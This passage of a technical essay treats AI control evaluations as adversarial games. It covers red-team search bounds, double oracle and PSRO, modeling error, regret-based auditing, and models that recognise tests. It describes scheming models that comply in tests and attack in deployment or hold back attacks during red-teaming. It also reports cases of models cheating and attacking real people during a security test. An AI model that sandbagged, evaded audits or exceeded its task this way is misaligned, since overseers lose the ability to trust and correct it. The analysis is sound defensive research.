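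Each method came close to the worst case against one opponent and fell about a third short of it against the other. Without the exact answers, a tester using only one method could not have told which case applied. Since every result is a lower bound, a tester can run several methods, retest with fresh trials, and keep the highest result. Results can also vary widely in AI control. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one safeguard missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful test attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

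Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training the attacker needed. A chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since the best possible opponent would always beat either one, but the first program's weakness is much harder to find. In a control evaluation, a measure of the attacker's effort is useful only when compared with the effort the real adversary could make.

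### Growing the table of strategies

A defender that changes its rule to stop the best known attack may open the way to another. The double oracle method handles this by improving both sides together. As described in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), it repeats these steps:

1. Start with a small table that contains a few strategies for each side.
2. Find the equilibrium of that table.
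3. For each side, find a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture among all strategies in the full game. The procedure that finds it is the oracle.
4. Add the best responses to the table and repeat. Stop when neither side has a response that improves on the table.

Suppose the model submits two pieces of code and 100 pieces of text and attacks one of them, while the defender can audit one. The defender loses 28 from an unaudited attack on code and 4 from one on text, and gains 3 from catching an attack. The method starts with both sides choosing the same piece of text. The adversary's oracle adds an attack on the first piece of code, and the defender's oracle then adds an audit of that piece.

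In this two-by-two table, the defender's expected loss is about 2.7. But the defender's mixture never covers the second piece of code, so its guarantee is still 28. In the next step, the adversary's oracle finds the attack on that piece, and the defender's oracle adds the matching audit. The defender now audits each piece of code half the time, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 12.5, and no attack on text causes a larger one. The method stops with three strategies per side out of 102.

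At every step, the two oracles give bounds on the value of the game. The adversary's best response gives an upper bound, which is what the defender's current mixture guarantees. The defender's best response gives a lower bound, which is what the adversary's mixture can force. In the two-by-two table, the upper bound was 28 and the lower bound was 2.7, so a defender that looked only at the table would have seen the more favorable figure, 2.7.

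With exact oracles, the method always ends at an equilibrium, because each step adds a new strategy and there are only finitely many strategies. However, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs partially observable stochastic games in which the plain method needs exponentially many steps. It also points to variants that are guaranteed to be efficient, including one that works with the sequence form.

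Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the method to games in which computing even one exact best response is infeasible. They store trained policies in the table and use reinforcement learning as the oracle. This has worked well in large games such as StarCraft, but the method's guarantee no longer holds. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that such training may fail to find a high-quality best response, especially in complex tasks. So if training finds no improvement, one may still exist. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses one approximate oracle and accordingly describes its end point as an approximate empirical equilibrium.

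For a control evaluation, PSRO is good at finding strong attacks but is a poor way to certify a rule, because its last attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the oracle comes with a proof that its response is within *ε* of the best, the loss from that response plus *ε* is an upper bound.

### Modeling error

A perfect search finds the worst case in the test environment, which may differ from the deployment environment. Small differences matter more in a long deployment because their effects accumulate.

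Suppose the test environment moves between states with slightly wrong probabilities. In every state and for every pair of actions, it assigns at most a share *η* of the probability to the wrong next states. Imagine running the test environment and the real system side by side, with the same strategies and the same starting state. As long as their histories agree, we can match their random draws so that the next states also agree with probability at least 1 − *η*. After *t* rounds, the two runs have separated with probability at most

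1 − (1 − *η*)ᵗ ≤ *tη*.

If the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, separated runs can differ by at most 1 per round. The expected total losses over *H* rounds therefore differ by at most

*B* = Σ [1 − (1 − *η*)ᵗ] ≤ *ηH*(*H* − 1)/2, summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

While *Hη* is small, ten times as many rounds allow about a hundred times as much error. With *η* = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Rounds | Largest possible total loss | Largest error *B* |
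|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

In the audit game, a round's loss can range from −3 to 10, so the errors are up to 13 times as large. Errors in the losses themselves have a smaller effect, because an error of 0.01 per round adds at most 0.01 per round to the total.

Researchers in reinforcement learning know the discounted version as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that the discounted totals can differ by at most

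1/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *η*)).

They also showed that no smaller bound is possible. In a version of their example, the model stays in a safe state forever, but the real system leaves that state with probability *η* per round and then loses 1 in every later round. With *η* = 0.001 and *γ* = 0.999, the predicted loss is 0 and the real loss is about 500, half of the largest possible total. The traditional form of the lemma gives a bound of 999 because it counts the same probability of error more than once.

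The bound holds for every adversary strategy at once, so it also limits the error in the guarantee. If a rule guarantees *G* in the model, it guarantees at most *G* + *B* in the real system. A rule that is optimal in the model can be worse than the real optimum by up to 2*B*, because the model's error can be as large as *B* for that rule and as large as *B* for the best real rule. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) shows similarly that, in games that aren't zero-sum, an equilibrium of a nearby model is an approximate equilibrium of the true game. The two games' equilibria may still be quite different.

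Keeping *B* below 1 over 1,000 rounds requires an *η* of about 2 in a million. To confirm by sampling that an unwanted transition is this rare, evaluators would need to run about 1.5 million trials without seeing it for each state and pair of actions where it might occur.

With no time limit, even a tiny error in the model can change the result completely. In the example with the safe state, the probability of eventually reaching the bad state is 0 in the model and 1 in the real system, however small *η* is. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) bounds the change in value for a class of games that includes reachability games, if the model and the real game agree on which transitions are possible. It also proves that this assumption is necessary. The bound can therefore still apply when a modeler misjudges the rate of a rare failure, but not when they round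 that rate down to zero.

Zero-sum payoffs make some modeling errors less harmful. If the real loss from a missed attack is 10.1 and the payoff table lists 10, any audit rate's guarantee changes by at most 0.1. A rule that relies on deterrence can do much worse, as it did when the defender overestimated the model's penalty and lost 7.4 per piece. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-Payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that when payoffs are long-run averages, small payoff errors have little effect on a strategy's worst-case value in zero-sum games but can change it greatly in other games.

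The modeler may also misjudge how long the deployment will last. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, proved that in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, each side has a strategy that stays nearly optimal even if the discount factor is slightly wrong. The strategy may need to depend on the history of play, as in the Big Match. Neyman leaves robustness to errors in the transition probabilities as an open problem.

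### Upper bounds

A modeler can get an upper bound on the real loss by computing the best response of an adversary at least as powerful as the real one, because giving the adversary more strategies cannot lower the maximum loss.

One way to get an upper bound is to give the adversary information it may not have. At an audit rate of 1/2, an adversary that sees every draw causes an expected loss of 5.5. The red team's result was 0.8, so the guarantee lies between 0.8 and 5.5. We can establish this range without finding the true figure, which is 3.5. A better red team would raise the lower bound, and a more realistic assumption about what the adversary sees would reduce the upper bound.

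Giving the modeled adversary extra information can also make its best response easy to compute. If the adversary sees the state and the defender's memory, the undecidability results for hidden states no longer apply, and a linear program finds the best response exactly.

The bound can be loose if the defender designed its rule for a weaker adversary. In the earlier game where a quarter of the tasks are sensitive, an audit rate of 5/7 guarantees a loss of at most 5/7 if the adversary can't tell which tasks are sensitive. If the modeler isn't sure about this and assumes the adversary can tell, the bound for the same audit rate rises to 2. Raising the audit rate to 7/8 lowers the bound to 7/8, which holds in both cases and is about 0.16 above the original guarantee.

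Another way to account for modeling error is to let the adversary control an uncertain part of the environment, as in robust Markov decision processes. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) studies the two-player version. This approach builds the error into the game, so the modeler doesn't have to add *B* afterward.

A bound from a simplified game carries over to the real system if all of these conditions hold:

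- For every strategy the real adversary has, the modeled adversary has one that causes at least as much loss.
- The deployed defender follows the modeled rule, has the information the rule needs, and keeps its draws as secret as the model assumes.
- The losses and chance probabilities are correct, or the modeler has added a limit on the resulting error.
- The maximum comes from an exact calculation or one with a proven error limit.

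The first condition is the hardest to check, because the modeler may have left out an action that nobody thought of. In the audit game, auditing everything guarantees a loss of at most 1. If the model had some way to make every audit miss, the loss would be 11, and checking the four numbers in the table would not reveal the omission. Modelers can protect against some omissions by setting a limit on an effect without specifying its causes. For example, if the adversary can choose any miss rate up to 20 percent, the bound covers every cause of missed attacks that stays within that limit, though the modeler must still judge what limit is right for the real system.

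### Guarantees without a model of the adversary

Adversarial online learning does not require predicting what the adversary will do. The defender adjusts its audit rate as it goes, and the theory gives an upper bound on its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. The √*T* result in the section on commitment, for learning which claims to audit, is such a bound.

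A standard algorithm, Hedge, gives each action a weight. After each round, it multiplies the weight by *e* to the power −*β* times the loss that the action caused or would have caused, where *β* is a small positive number. It then chooses the next action with probability proportional to the weights. For two actions whose losses lie within a range of 13, as in the audit game, the best choice of *β* keeps the expected regret over *T* rounds below

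13 × √(*T* ln 2 / 2).

For 1,000 rounds this is 242, or about 0.24 per round, and the limit per round shrinks toward zero as *T* grows.

At any attack rate, the better of always auditing and never auditing loses at most 5/7 per round, so Hedge loses at most about 0.96 per round whatever the model does. Against a model that never attacks, Hedge loses at most 0.24 per round, while a fixed audit rate of 5/7 would lose 0.71. The defender therefore gets most of the benefit of trusting an honest model without estimating how likely the model is to be honest.

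This form of the algorithm requires the defender to learn whether each unaudited piece contained an attack. Other versions learn only from audits, but their regret bounds are larger.

A regret bound limits the total regret over all rounds, so it allows the defender to take losses while it learns. Suppose the model complies for 900 rounds and then attacks in each of the last 100. By round 900, Hedge has reduced its audit rate to about 0.6 percent. It raises the rate after the attacks begin, but about 68 of the 100 attacks get through, compared with about 29 at a fixed audit rate of 5/7. Its regret is about 110, well within the limit of 242.

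This makes regret bounds unsuitable when one failure is catastrophic. If the loss from a missed attack is 10,000 instead of 10, the bound for 1,000 rounds grows to about 186,000, or nearly 19 catastrophes. Average regret is still guaranteed to become small eventually, but the deployment may not survive that long.

The hindsight comparison also holds the adversary's actions fixed. Under a different audit rule, a scheming model might have attacked at other times or not at all, and a caught model might have lost its access. A defender can therefore have low regret and still do much worse than with a rule that deterred the model from the start.

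### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model's own behavior relies on the model behaving the same way in deployment. In the game, this means the test and the deployment must belong to the same information set. If the model can tell them apart, it can choose a different attack rate for each, and the deployment rate can't be inferred from the test rate. A scheming model could comply throughout the test and attack every time in deployment.

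UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

When a model can distinguish tests from deployment only imperfectly, test results still limit its possible attack rate in deployment, but less tightly. Suppose a model is suspicious in 96 percent of test runs and never in deployment, and attacks only when it isn't suspicious. Its attack rate in deployment is then 25 times its rate in the test. If 300 test runs contain no attacks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the attack rate is about 1 percent for the test and 25 percent for deployment. If the model is suspicious in every test run, no number of runs gives any limit. The real figures could be better or worse, since a model may consider that it is being tested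 without believing it, and may also be suspicious in deployment.

A model's written output can understate how often it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. As cheema points out, this figure doesn't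 show how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The author describes the results as very tentative.

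Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where all six models they studied behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion of being tested by assuming that it always behaves worse in real use.

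Bad test results lose less of their value as evidence than good ones do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

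A control evaluation is less exposed to this problem because a red team is assigned to produce the attacks. But red teams often use AI models to design and carry out attacks. If they use the model under evaluation, and it is scheming and recognizes the test, it could hold back its best attacks. Its suspicion would then cause search error, and the evaluators might conclude from the weak attacks that the safeguards were strong.

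Random audits of real deployment work don't require the defender to disguise a test, because the defender can choose which pieces to audit after the model has finished them. If audits of 300 randomly chosen pieces find no attacks, and the audits would have caught any attack in those pieces, the defender can be 95 percent confident that the model attacked in less than about 1 percent of its work during that period. A scheming model can still raise its attack rate later, and the harm may already have happened by the time an audit finds the first attack.
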